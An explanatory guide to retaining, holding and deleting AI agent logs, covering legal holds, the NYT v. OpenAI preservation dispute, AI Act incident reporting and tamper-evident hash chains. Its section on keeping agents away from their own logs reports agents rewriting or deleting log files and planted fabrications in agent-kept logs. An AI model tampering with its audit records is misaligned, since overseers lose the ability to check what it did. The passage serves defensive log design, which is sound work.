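If a company deletes an order, the message that led to it and the web page behind that message on different dates, it will sometimes be left with an order it can't explain. That is a fair reason to keep the message and the page for longer than usual, but the company can't simply apply the order's three-year period to them. It has to justify the longer period for those records with evidence, such as how late it tends to discover bad trades. At the end of a mission, it can copy the entries a law requires into a separate store and give everything else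 its own, usually shorter, period.

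## When must scheduled deletion be suspended?

An organisation must stop deleting records that would matter in a lawsuit or official investigation once it reasonably expects one. The instruction to stop is called a legal hold, and it overrides the retention schedule for those records only.

In the United States, the duty to suspend scheduled deletion can begin before anyone files a lawsuit. The News Plaintiffs (2026), a group of publishers suing OpenAI, rely on *Fujitsu v. Federal Express*, a 2001 appeals court decision under which the duty arises when a party knows that evidence is relevant to litigation, or should have known that it may be relevant to a future case. A traveller's letter threatening to sue over a second hotel charge would normally trigger the duty, but a bad review of the hotel's breakfast would not. Many complaints are less clear, so the organisation should record when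 it decided whether to suspend deletion, and why. In Europe, the GDPR's exception for legal claims can allow a company to keep the same records.

### A complaint on day 25

Suppose a US travel company deletes its full activity logs 30 days after a mission ends. The Japan mission ended on 20 April, so its log is due for deletion on 20 May. On 15 May, the traveller gets home, finds two hotel charges on a card statement and writes to the company, threatening to sue unless it refunds one.

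The company first decides that the letter triggers a hold and records which mission it covers. An engineer then adds the mission's hash to a list that the deletion program checks before it deletes anything. Without this step, the program would still run at midnight and delete the records, even if staff had been emailed to keep them. The News Plaintiffs cite *Skyline Steel v. PilePro*, a 2015 New York decision that requires a party to actively prevent accidental loss as well as not destroy evidence on purpose.

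The next job is to find the linked records, many of which are on other schedules or in other hands.

| Record | Holder | Deletion date without a hold | Action on 15 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full log, including the hotel site's replies | Travel company | 20 May | Suspend deletion |
| Approved text and mission log | Person server | The server's own schedule | Suspend deletion, or ask the server's operator to |
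| Prompts and the model's replies | Model provider | 30 days after each exchange | Ask for a copy at once |
| Booking and payment records | Hotel site | The site's own schedule | Ask the site in writing to keep them |
| The version of the code that handles retries | Travel company | The next software update | Save a copy |
| Passport scan | Travel company | Its usual date | Delete as planned, unless the claim turns on it |

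The model provider's copy is the most urgent. The provider deletes each exchange 30 days after it happens, not 30 days after the mission ends, so anything the agent sent between 7 and 14 April is already gone. The exchanges from 20 April, when the agent booked the hotel, are due for deletion on 20 May. In *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands*, Lightcap (2025) describes a typical policy. OpenAI removes the inputs and outputs of its API, the service through which other businesses' software uses its models, after 30 days unless the law requires it to keep them. A customer's letter asking it to wait may not count as a legal requirement, so getting a copy is safer, though there would be nothing to copy under a zero data retention agreement.

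The same goes for subcontractors, such as a hosting company that rotates backups or a monitoring service that stores errors for two weeks. A US litigant's duty to hand over records covers those in its "possession, custody, or control", and a record the travel company has a right to demand from a supplier may be under its control. But the company can't insist that its suppliers stop deleting records unless its contracts let it.

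The company should put the held records in a separate, searchable store that only its lawyers and an investigator can open, because the hold doesn't justify using them for anything else. On 20 May the deletion program runs as usual for every other mission, and someone checks that it skipped this one.

The company then reviews the hold as it learns more. If the investigator finds that the retry code paid twice after an error message, the company should extend the hold to other missions with the same error, since those travellers may have claims too. If the hotel billed twice instead, the company can release the records about flights. Once the traveller has accepted a refund and settled the claim, a lawyer releases the hold in writing so that the log isn't kept indefinitely. Since the 30 days have already passed, the company then deletes the log and the copies it made for the hold straight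 away, unless another law requires it to keep some of them.

### What happens if the log is lost

If the company had forgotten about the deletion program and lost the log on 20 May, a federal judge would apply Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. The current version, in effect since December 2015, covers only electronically stored information. It governs what a judge may do when someone has breached the existing duty to preserve evidence. According to a court quoted in *Rule 37(e) Today* (2016), it creates no new duty to do so.

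According to *Amended Rule 37(e)*, the other side must first establish three things: the company should have preserved the information because litigation was under way or expected, it lost the information because it failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it, and the information can't be restored or replaced through further discovery, the stage at which each side obtains evidence from the other. If a log was deleted on schedule before anyone could have expected a claim, the first condition isn't met, so the rule doesn't punish ordinary deletion. If the hotel site still has a record of both payment requests, the third condition may not be met.

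If the traveller passes all of these tests, a judge who finds that the loss harmed the traveller's case may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice", such as making the company pay the traveller's costs or barring it from relying on what is left of the log. The most severe measures require a finding that the company intended to deprive the traveller of the information. The judge may then presume that the log was unfavourable to the company, tell the jury that it may or must presume so, or decide the whole case against the company.

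Before 2015, federal courts disagreed about whether carelessness was enough for an adverse inference, a presumption that the lost evidence was unfavourable to the party that lost it. *Rule 37(e)* (2015) lists the Second Circuit, which covers New York, among those that had accepted negligence in some circumstances. The committee that wrote the new rule reasoned that evidence lost by accident could have helped either side. The missing log might have shown that the hotel billed twice, and a presumption against the travel company would then make it lose a case it would have won with the log. The inference is much safer when someone destroys a record on purpose, because they usually expect the record to hurt them.

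In *Borum et al v. Brentwood Village, LLC et al* (2019), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia applied this distinction after an employee of One DC, one of the plaintiffs, deleted relevant data once the lawsuit had begun. The judge awarded the defendants some of their fees and costs but refused to dismiss One DC from the case, because there was no finding of intent. The drawback is that the injured party has to prove the other side's intent, often without the best evidence of what it has lost. A company that carelessly loses its agents' logs risks having to pay fees and costs, even when its opponent may have lost the only explanation of what an agent did.

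Standards also vary between courts. IADC's *To Have and to Hold* (2023), a paper for defence lawyers, warns that conduct one court accepts may bring sanctions in another.

### The OpenAI preservation order

Rule 37(e) is at issue in the copyright litigation over ChatGPT. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft on 27 December 2023, and other news organisations followed. They allege that OpenAI copied millions of articles to train its models and that ChatGPT sometimes reproduces those articles in its replies. The output logs, which record users' conversations, are the most direct evidence of such reproduction. The Times reminded OpenAI in writing in January 2024 to preserve the logs.

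OpenAI kept most conversations by default but continued to delete others, including those users asked it to remove. A year later the publishers asked for a court order. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang at first refused to make OpenAI keep everything, and asked whether it could instead set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI cited its users' wishes and "numerous privacy laws and regulations". By May it had still not told the court whether it would set the data aside without an order. In an *Order* of 13 May 2025, Wang told OpenAI to keep and segregate all output logs it would otherwise delete from then on, even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it.

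The order covered users of ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and API customers without a zero data retention agreement. It did not affect users of ChatGPT Edu or Enterprise. Wang confirmed at a hearing on 27 May that Enterprise was excluded. Bloomberg's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025) reports that Wang also said at the hearing that the order was "not forever" and that the data would not become public.

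OpenAI had two main objections. The day after the order, OpenAI (2025) wrote that complying would force it to disregard legal, contractual, regulatory and ethical commitments to hundreds of millions of people and many organisations, nearly all of whom had nothing to do with the lawsuit. It also argued that the order was disproportionate because the company had already kept tens of billions of conversations that the publishers had not yet begun to analyse.

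The publishers answered that the deleted chats might differ from the others. Wang's second *Order*, of 16 May 2025, repeats a hypothetical example from the January hearing, in which a user finds a way to get Times articles through ChatGPT without paying, hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to delete the chats. If many users did this, a sample of any size drawn from the surviving chats would understate the copying. This is a good reason to preserve at least some of the deleted chats, even though OpenAI had kept billions of others. The example doesn't show how common such users were. Wang left that question open and invited proposals for testing whether the deleted chats differed from the surviving ones.

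District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 26 June. He found it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). The court also had OpenAI search a sample of its logs to measure what it had lost, but the result is redacted in the publishers' public filing.

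### How the freeze ended

*Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025), negotiated by the two sides and dated 9 October, released OpenAI from preserving newly deleted chats as of 26 September. OpenAI had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from requests that came from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep preserving the logs of accounts linked to nearly 90 listed website domains, many of them news sites, wherever the requests came from. Both sides reserved their rights under Rule 37(e).

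On 22 October Lightcap wrote that OpenAI had returned to its normal deletion practices but was still storing a limited set of user data from April to September 2025. The data probably starts before the May order because OpenAI takes up to 30 days to delete a chat, so some April chats still existed when the order arrived. Only a small, audited legal and security team could open the stored data, and OpenAI had not given it to the publishers or the court.

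### The 20 million conversations

The best-known dispute in the case is about different data, the conversations from December 2022 to November 2024 that OpenAI had kept in the ordinary way. The publishers asked to examine a sample of 120 million, OpenAI proposed 20 million, and the publishers accepted that as a first step. OpenAI then removed identifying details from the sample but declined to hand over all of it.

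Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample in November 2025. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025) argued to Stein that disclosure on this scale was incompatible with the requirement that discovery be proportionate, and that Wang had acknowledged that users' privacy concerns were sincere but then minimised them. The News Plaintiffs (2025) called those concerns a pretext for withholding evidence. In *OpenAI accuses NY Times of wanting to invade millions of users' privacy*, a Times spokesperson told Fox News that no user's privacy was at risk, because OpenAI itself would anonymise the chats and a protective order would limit their use.

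Judge Stein sided with the publishers on 5 January 2026. He gave less weight to privacy than in an earlier wiretap case, because users had voluntarily given their conversations to OpenAI, which kept them in the normal course of business. He also noted that OpenAI had identified no case requiring a court to choose the least burdensome form of discovery. Both points are legally sound, but a chat can name a friend or a patient who never volunteered anything, and it is difficult to reliably anonymise 20 million free-form conversations.

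OpenAI had meanwhile delivered a version in December with more than 19 billion redactions, roughly a thousand per conversation. Wang called it "unusable" at a hearing on 15 January, and OpenAI supplied a less heavily redacted version a week later. In March Wang also ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million older logs, from before it introduced a filter to block reproduction of protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

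### The dispute over sanctions

On 9 July 2026 the publishers asked the court to penalise OpenAI. They say OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the Times sued, destroyed nearly all of its API logs, and compressed tens of billions of other chats so nobody could search them. They also say it kept deleting after the May 2025 order and had to replace more than a million of the chats chosen for the sample because they no longer existed. It replaced another 731,402 because of what it called a processing error.

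The publishers also accuse OpenAI of misleading the court about what it could do. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had no existing way to preserve only the conversations that referred to the publishers' content. The publishers say that by then it had built tools to search chats for their articles and had assembled 78 million conversations with identifying details removed. If so, the court might have been able to issue a much narrower order from the start, one that intruded far less on other users.

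These are one side's allegations, and much of the testimony behind them is blacked out. The publishers write that OpenAI considered complying with the May order and then took no steps to do so, but an earlier document they agreed to, the October stipulation, refers to separate data tables that OpenAI created in response to that order. Both accounts could be partly true if OpenAI set some data aside and missed the rest. MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply in August that the publishers wanted an "end run around proving their case", and that it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars on discovery. In OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, the company accuses the Times, which also has a duty to preserve evidence, of deleting evidence about its own use of OpenAI's models.

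Citing several powers, the publishers want the judge to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million chats, to treat it as established that the logs contain substantial copying, and to tell the jury so. Under Rule 37(b), a judge can punish the breach of a court order without finding the intent that Rule 37(e) requires for its most severe sanctions, so the wording of the May order and OpenAI's response to it matter a great deal. Wang had put off an earlier request for sanctions in March.

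The main case is also undecided. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reported on 2 November that the parties were waiting for a summary judgment ruling, which can decide issues without a trial. The Times has spent more than $28 million on its legal fights with AI companies (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*).

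### One mission or everyone's data

The travel company's hold covers one mission and a few linked records. For four and a half months, the May 2025 order covered the deleted chats of everyone who used the affected services. The scopes differ partly because the traveller is disputing two payments, whereas the publishers want to know how often ChatGPT reproduces their work, which nobody can learn from a single user's chats.

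It also depends on how an operator organises its logs. The travel company can find its records by mission hash, date and software version, so it can give a court a precise list. An operator that stores all its agents' activity in one undivided stream may have to choose between keeping everything and risking the loss of evidence. The law firm Duane Morris, in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, sees the move from a blanket order to a list of domains as a sign that courts will adapt when the parties document technical limits and conflicts with privacy law. An operator is better off documenting these before a judge issues an order.

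A narrow hold can still miss evidence. For example, the source of a false note in the agent's memory may be in the log of an earlier mission. If the claim is that an agent often double-books, the operator could hold the logs of every mission with that error and a random sample of the other logs, including some that users have asked it to delete. That would meet Wang's concern about biased samples without holding every customer's records.

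### Serious incidents under the AI Act

An official investigation can require a hold even if nobody sues. Under Article 73 of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must tell national authorities about serious incidents. These include deaths; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. A recruitment agent unlawfully rejecting every applicant over 50 might qualify, but a second hotel charge wouldn't.

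Standard Intelligence's *Serious incident reporting* gives the deadlines for reporting an incident. After becoming aware of the incident, a provider has at most 15 days to report it in most cases, 10 if someone has died, and two for a widespread infringement of fundamental rights or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report can be incomplete, so a provider doesn't have to finish its analysis within two days.

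The provider must also investigate, but until it has informed the authorities, its investigation may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Rewriting an agent's system prompt, replacing its model or clearing its memory could each do this. Revoking the agent's missions and credentials stops it from acting without changing any of these parts, and the provider can then run its tests on a copy.

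The ban on changing the system doesn't mention deleting its logs, but a provider that let them expire would struggle to investigate the incident or cooperate with the authorities, as the article also requires. The AI Act's six-month minimum retention period protects many of these logs at first, but an inquiry can last longer, so the provider should suspend their deletion as soon as it learns of the incident.

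The European Commission published draft guidance and a template for reporting serious incidents in September 2025. In its announcement, *AI Act* (2025), the Commission asked for examples of how the reporting duty interacts with other reporting rules. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance* describes the draft's main subjects as the definition of a serious incident, the duties of those involved, the template and the overlap with other EU laws. Log preservation is not among them, so providers can't count on the guidance to specify which logs to hold.

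Article 73 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. It covers only high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the main rules for those systems, so the article will probably have little practical effect before December 2027. If a provider's agent causes serious harm before then, the provider may still face a lawsuit or an inquiry under other laws, and either can justify a hold.

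## Can personal data be removed without spoiling the log as evidence?

An operator can usually remove personal data without spoiling the log as evidence, if it prepares before the agent starts work. A log is convincing evidence when nobody could have altered it, but erasure deliberately alters it. Suppose an auditor opens the log of the Japan trip and finds a gap where the companion's medical needs used to be. The operator may have granted an erasure request, or an employee may have hidden a mistake, and the auditor can't tell which from the gap. The operator can delete the text in a way that still lets the auditor confirm that the rest of the log is unchanged. But the auditor can't recover the deleted text, so every deletion removes some evidence.

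### Keeping the agent away from its own log

Investigators use the log to check on the agent, so the agent must not be able to rewrite or delete it. Agents in the OpenAI case did this to some log files, and an intruder who takes over an agent through a malicious web page could do the same. Many agents keep their log in an ordinary file. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) reports successful tampering with the logs of three of the four agents tested.

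In *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) propose that a separate service record what an agent does. They write that an agent's records of itself can be useful but can't prove to an outsider what it did. For the Japan trip, the software that carries the agent's calls to its booking tools could log each call as it goes through, using a login that the agent doesn't have.

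Append-only storage gives the log some protection by allowing new entries but blocking changes to old ones, although an administrator can often switch that rule off. Write-once storage is stricter, because it prevents anyone from changing or deleting a file until a date the operator set in advance. This preserves evidence very well, but it also locks in personal data that the operator may have to erase. If the operator locks the full log for three years, it can't honour the companion's erasure request in the second month. The operator should either keep the lock shorter than the retention period of the most sensitive item in the file, or lock only hashes and encrypted text.

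### A hash chain with a hole in it

A tamper-evident log makes changes detectable, even if the storage doesn't prevent them. It can do this with hashes, the same short strings that give AAuth missions their names. For each entry, the logging software picks a long random number, called a salt, and hashes the salt and the content together. It then hashes the result together with the previous link in the chain:

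c(i) = H(salt(i) || content(i))

h(i) = H(h(i−1) || c(i))

H is the hash procedure, the double bar joins two pieces of data end to end, and h(0) is a fixed starting value. The commitment, c(i), ties the operator to one particular content without revealing it. The link, h(i), depends on every entry so far. Here is a chain of four entries, with invented codes much shorter than real hashes.

| Entry | Content | Commitment c(i) | Link h(i) |
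|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user approves the itinerary | 7f2a | 19ad |
| 2 | The server permits a hotel booking of up to $900 | b81c | c60f |
| 3 | The agent asks the hotel for diabetic meals for the companion | 3e90 | 82b7 |
| 4 | The agent reports the booking | d455 | f31e |

The companion then asks for erasure. The operator deletes the content and the salt of entry 3 but keeps its commitment, 3e90. To check the log, an auditor recomputes the commitments of entries 1, 2 and 4 from their contents and salts, and takes 3e90 as given. The auditor then rebuilds the links:

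- H(h(0) || 7f2a) = 19ad
- H(19ad || b81c) = c60f
- H(c60f || 3e90) = 82b7
- H(82b7 || d455) = f31e

The last link is the same as before, because the links depend only on the commitments and the operator has kept all four. If someone had raised the limit in entry 2 to $1,900, that entry's commitment would no longer be b81c, and every link from entry 2 on would be different.

*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes an authorisation system for agents that keeps a log of this kind. The system encrypts each entry's content and clears it when the retention period ends. The entry's place in the chain remains, and the system adds a new entry to record the redaction. Its checking tool reports the first break in the chain and whether an entry is missing or altered.

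The salt protects content that an outsider could guess. Suppose the hotel's form offers 20 special meals, and the software always words the entry the same way. Without a salt, anyone who knew the companion's name and saw the commitment could hash the 20 possible sentences and find the one that gives 3e90. Dates of birth are hardly safer, since a century has only about 36,500 days. With a random 128-bit salt, the guesser would have to try up to 2^128 (about 3.4 × 10^38) salts for each sentence. Each entry needs its own salt, and the operator must delete that salt along with the content, including from backups.

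After the deletion, the auditor knows that a third entry existed and where it stood in the log, but not what it was about. It might have been a meal request or a warning from the hotel that the dates were wrong. The hashes can't show whether the operator deleted only what it should have. To preserve more information, the operator can commit separately to the harmless parts of an entry, such as its time, the tool and the result, and delete only the sensitive part. It can also log who deleted the text, when and on what grounds, as aiAuthZ does in part. The auditor still has to trust the operator's account of what the missing text was.

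When entries 1 and 2 reach the end of their retention period, the operator can delete them completely, including their commitments, and keep c60f as the new starting value. The auditor can still check every later entry.

### Why an outsider needs the latest hash

An operator that controls the whole log can defeat the chain. It could raise the limit in entry 2, recompute all the later links in a fraction of a second, and present a log that passes every test. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that an append-only log under the operator's control doesn't remove the need to trust the operator.

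The operator therefore has to give a copy of the latest link to an outsider before anyone has a reason to change the log. If the outsider has held f31e since 20 April, a chain that ends in a different value will show that someone has tampered with the log, whether by rewriting it or by cutting the last entry. An operator that hands over a link every hour could still rewrite the most recent hour of entries.

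The outsider might be the customer's auditor or a timestamping service that follows the RFC 3161 specification and signs a hash together with the time. *Mandato* (2026), a proposal for controlling agents' actions, states that timestamps and seals from a "qualified" provider also carry a legal presumption of integrity in the EU. Another option is a transparency log, an append-only record that outsiders can inspect, like the public ones that list websites' security certificates. None of these needs to see the content. However, Kuehlewind and Birkholz warn that registering even a bare hash reveals that an interaction took place at a certain time. Registering one link an hour for all missions reveals less than registering one for each action.

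Operators with large logs can use a Merkle tree instead of a simple chain. The software hashes the commitments in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash, the root, is left. In a log of four entries, the operator can prove that entry 3 belongs under the root by supplying the commitment of entry 4 and the combined hash of entries 1 and 2. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for one entry in a million needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. In a simple chain of the same length, checking an early entry against the latest link could take nearly a million commitments. A tree also lets the operator prove one booking to a traveller without showing anyone else's entries.

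Neither structure can detect an action that nobody logged. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in a log kept by an agent's own software. A hash chain over that log preserved the false record and flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28. *Mandato* promises that an auditor can verify completeness without trusting the operator, but that can hold only for entries that reached the log. The same limit applies to AAuth's mission log wherever it depends on the agent's own reports.

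### When the deleted words were signed

A digital signature shows that the holder of a private key vouched for an exact text, and the check fails if a single letter changes. *Authorization Evidence and Audit Trail for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a token carry a signed record of the user's consent. The record contains the text the user saw, how the user confirmed it and when. The server that issues the token signs all of this together with the record's identifier. The paper's sample text is "Add items under $50 to cart". A text for the Japan trip might name the companion, and blanking out that name later would invalidate the signature. An auditor could not then tell the redacted record from a forged one.

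Liu and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend keeping personal data out of the record from the start, for instance by using a code for the operation instead of a description. This is the safest course, but their draft also requires the server to record exactly what the user saw. The server would therefore have to leave personal details out of the text it shows the user, which may make the consent less informed.

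They also suggest keeping the record longer than the personal data in it. To make this work, the token can carry a reference to the record instead of the record itself. The server then has to redact only the copy in its own store, and the tokens never carry the companion's name to the services.

The reference deals with scattered copies, but the signature still won't match the stored record after the redaction. The server could sign the redacted version, but that would only show that it now vouches for the shorter text. It would be better for the server to sign a commitment like the one in the hash chain, using a salted hash of the displayed text. It could later delete the text and the salt without affecting the signature. The auditor would still know that the user had clicked a button at 13:50 to confirm something.

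Liu and colleagues warn that even an intact signature proves only that the server recorded a confirmation, which a dishonest or hacked server could invent. For stronger proof, they suggest adding a signature from the user.

Redacting a name from AAuth's approved text may not hide it. The redacted text no longer matches the hash that identifies the mission, but that hash has no secret salt, so anyone who has both could try likely names in the gap until the hash matched. Hardt's sample mission avoids this by referring to "two adults". If a name gets into the approved text, deleting the whole text is safer than blanking out the name.

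### Checking a signature after the key has changed

A service confirms whose key signed an AAuth request by using public keys that the issuer of the agent's identity publishes and regularly replaces. Once the issuer removes an old key from its list, nobody can repeat the check by looking up that key.

The archive that Hardt recommends for lasting proof should therefore include the result of the check and a trusted timestamp, as well as the signed request and its token or public key. It can also include a copy of the issuer's published key. The operator has to collect all this while the issuer's key is still available. The timestamp matters because an old private key may leak. A thief could use it in 2028 to sign a booking request dated April 2026, but couldn't get an honest outside service to supply a timestamp from that April. Liu and colleagues recommend a separate signing key for consent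 records that outlive their tokens, so that the server can change its token key without affecting those records.

This archive makes people easier to track. Hardt concedes that "archived signatures and keys are correlatable", which means someone could use them to link requests to each other. AAuth recommends giving each service a different code for the same user, so that the flight site and the hotel site can't match their customers. An archive that shows the same agent key on both sites' requests would undo that protection. Hardt asks operators to limit how long they keep such archives and who can open them. An operator could also archive only the signatures on payments and approvals, and skip those on dozens of price searches.

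### What each technique leaves behind

Pseudonymisation replaces identifiers with codes that someone can link back to a person only with separately held information. Redaction removes selected content and keeps the rest. Cryptographic erasure makes encrypted data unreadable by destroying the decryption key. These three methods affect the entry about the companion's meals differently.

| Technique | Change to the entry | What stays behind | What an auditor can still learn |
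|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudonymisation | A code such as P-17 replaces the name | The rest of the entry, and a table linking P-17 to the name | What happened, and which entries concern the same person |
| Redaction | The operator deletes the name, the meal or both | The rest of the entry, and a gap | Anything that didn't depend on the deleted words |
| Cryptographic erasure | The operator destroys the key to the encrypted content | Unreadable text, its approximate size, and any details outside the encryption | That the entry existed and where it stood |

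Careless redaction can destroy evidence and still expose people. *Where the Evidence Lives* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects in 240 simulated runs of data-processing tasks, 210 of them with a planted fault. In one run, the task should have produced 64 records belonging to customer A but produced 16 belonging to customer B. The researchers removed personal data from the logs in various ways, then tested whether a diagnostic program could correct the output and whether an attacker could pick the right customer from a list of 32.

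One method replaced anything that matched a pattern, such as an email address, with a placeholder. In the run with the wrong customer, it replaced both customers' identifiers, so the program could no longer detect that they differed. It also missed an encoded copy of A's email address in a notification. Across the study, this method led to the right output in only 140 of the 210 faulty runs, and the attacker still identified the customer in 225 of all 240 runs.

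Two other methods led to the right output in all 210, and the attacker found no one by searching for identifiers. One gave each customer a different code that stayed the same throughout a run. The other replaced the identities with a fact about them, such as that none of the records belonged to the requested customer. The second hotel charge could be handled the same way. An investigator may not need the card number if the log shows whether both charges went to the same card.

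The zeros should be read with some caution, because the researchers wrote their coding tool for the same kinds of identifier that the attacker searched for. An attacker who already knew how many records each customer had could identify the customer in 97 of the 240 runs, whichever method the researchers used. Removing certain counts from the version with added facts stopped this attack and didn't affect the repairs. A second, independently written program got the right output in all 42 of its faulty runs with the codes, but in only 39 with the facts. Operators should therefore test their redacted logs with the tools their investigators will use.

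Codes that change with every run can make agents with memory harder to investigate. An investigator tracing a false note from one mission to a later one may need to know that both missions belonged to the same user. The operator could keep a table that connects the codes, but anyone who can open it can also identify the user.

### Recognising people without their names

Prompts and reasoning traces are harder to clean than customer records, because ordinary details can identify a person. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) tested this with 822 synthetic interviews based on public information about real people. They removed all personal names and asked AI models to identify each person, usually with web search. The five best configurations each identified 47–48% of the people correctly.

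Wen and Li then masked other named items, such as organisations and places, in a sample of the interviews that models had been able to identify. At least one model still named the person in 85.3% of the sample. Replacing revealing details with plausible false ones halved the models' average accuracy, but an operator can't do that to an audit log without adding false evidence. The people in the study had introduced themselves on Reddit and had public web pages, so an ordinary traveller would probably be harder to identify.

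The risk extends to real prompts. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) reports an attack that linked at least one conversation to its author for 50–75% of users in SWE-Chat, a software-engineering dataset, and about 10% of users in WildChat, a collection of general chatbot conversations. Both figures are for a false-acceptance rate of 10%, so some of the attacker's matches would be wrong. Such attacks are also cheap. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues spent $1 to $4 on each online profile they tried to identify.

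An operator should therefore assume that prompts without names are still personal data and set a date for deleting them. The EDPB has opened a consultation on draft anonymisation guidelines, according to Gornitzky's *EDPB Publishes New Guidance on Blockchain, Anonymisation and Web Scraping for AI* (2026), so its view of when data stops being personal may become clearer.

### How long does cryptographic erasure last?

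Cryptographic erasure has the advantage of reaching every copy. If the backups contain only encrypted text, destroying one key makes them all unreadable at once, as long as the key isn't in the backups too.

The operator also has to destroy the right key. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a log that derives each event's key from a parent key. Deleting an event's key achieves nothing while the parent key exists, because the event's key can be derived again. Destroying the parent key makes every event under it unreadable. An operator that may have to erase one traveller's data at a time could instead give each mission its own random key, with a separate one for health details. *Agent Flight Recorder* presents key destruction as an operational tool and doesn't claim that it satisfies the GDPR's right to erasure.

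The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) come close to answering this question. A blockchain is a log of linked hashes, usually with copies held by many organisations. Under the guidelines, encrypted personal data is still personal data, and so is a salted hash of it. Deleting the key should make the encrypted data unintelligible, and deleting the salt should prevent anyone from linking the hash to the original, provided that the salt was long and random and that nobody has leaked the key or salt or broken the procedure. The remaining record is then meaningless, but others can still use it to verify the rest of the chain. The same is true of entry 3 after its deletion.

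This reasoning supports the hash chain, but the EDPB is wary of relying on it. It accepts a keyed hash or a commitment as proof that data exists elsewhere, but advises against recording personal data on a blockchain in encrypted or hashed form because the data is then so hard to erase. It recommends other tools where such strong integrity isn't necessary, and doesn't accept technical impossibility as an excuse for breaking the GDPR. An operator with its own log is in a better position than users of a shared blockchain because it can delete the encrypted text and eventually the hashes.

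Destroying a key protects people only while the cipher remains secure. The EDPB writes that all encryption systems have "an undetermined, but limited, lifespan", and it asks organisations to consider advances such as quantum computers. Someone who copies the encrypted log in 2026 can keep it until the cipher can be broken. The companion's diabetes may still be sensitive information then, even if the price of a hotel room in Tokyo no longer matters. The operator should delete the encrypted text wherever it can, and rely on destroying the key only for copies it can't delete yet, such as old backups and files under a write-once lock.

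## How is a retention and deletion policy set for agent missions?

An organisation sets a retention policy by deciding what each type of record is for and how long that purpose lasts. One period for the whole log would be too long for passport scans or too short for payment approvals. The table below applies this method, with invented periods, to the web pages the agent read while planning the Japan trip.

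| Step | Web pages the agent read |
|---|---|
| 1. List the record and its copies | In the full log and in nightly backups |
| 2. Name a purpose | Investigating malicious pages and wrong bookings |
| 3. Find legal minimums and limits | No minimum for a travel agent; the GDPR limits storage of any personal data on the pages |
| 4. Estimate when problems surface | Mostly within 30 days, judging by past complaints |
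| 5. Choose a period and the event that starts it | 30 days from termination |
| 6. Assign access | Two named investigators, with a log of each time they open a record |
| 7. Define holds | A threatened claim or an official inquiry suspends deletion for that mission |
| 8. Delete | The live copy on day 30, backups by day 60 |
| 9. Record the deletion | The mission's hash, the type of record, the date and the rule applied |

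The UK regulator, the ICO, gives similar advice in *How long can we keep logs for?*, updated in November 2025, but doesn't suggest a number of days. It advises organisations to base the period on business need and any other applicable law, and to allow for internal investigations and criminal proceedings, which may take longer. They should also consider how much they are storing, whether they have room to store it safely, and whether they can retrieve it efficiently. The advice is for police forces and other law enforcement bodies, so it doesn't bind a travel company. But the point about retrieval applies to everyone, because a log that nobody can search is of little use as evidence and still puts people's privacy at risk.

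### Estimating when problems surface

A company can estimate how long faulty actions go unreported by counting the days from each one to the first related complaint, refund or security report in its own records. Delays measured elsewhere range from days to months, so they are a poor substitute.

A hypothetical travel company has agents that complete 1,000 missions a day. It finds that 70% of incidents surface within 30 days, 90% within 180 days and 98% within 365 days. The number of logs it holds equals its daily missions multiplied by the retention period in days.

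| Retention period | Incidents that surface in time, out of 100 | Logs held | Gain for each extra 10,000 logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 70 | 30,000 | 23.3 incidents |
| 180 days | 90 | 180,000 | 1.3 incidents |
| 365 days | 98 | 365,000 | 0.4 incidents |

The first 30 days of retention cover by far the most incidents per log kept. Extending the period to 180 days adds 150,000 logs and covers 20 more of every hundred incidents. Extending it to a year adds another 185,000 logs and covers eight more. If one mission in a thousand goes wrong, 99.9% of the logs record missions without an incident.

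These figures aren't enough to make the choice, because they count every incident equally. The company can reasonably stop at 30 days if the late reports are mostly about small overcharges, but it has a much stronger case for 180 days or more if they are about stolen identities.

The percentages may also make a short retention period look better than it is. A company that deletes its logs after 30 days often can't confirm later complaints, so it may leave them out of its count. A service that launched six months ago can't yet have any record of problems that take a year to surface. The company should record late complaints even when it can no longer investigate them, and recalculate the percentages as the service gets older.

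### Missions that never close

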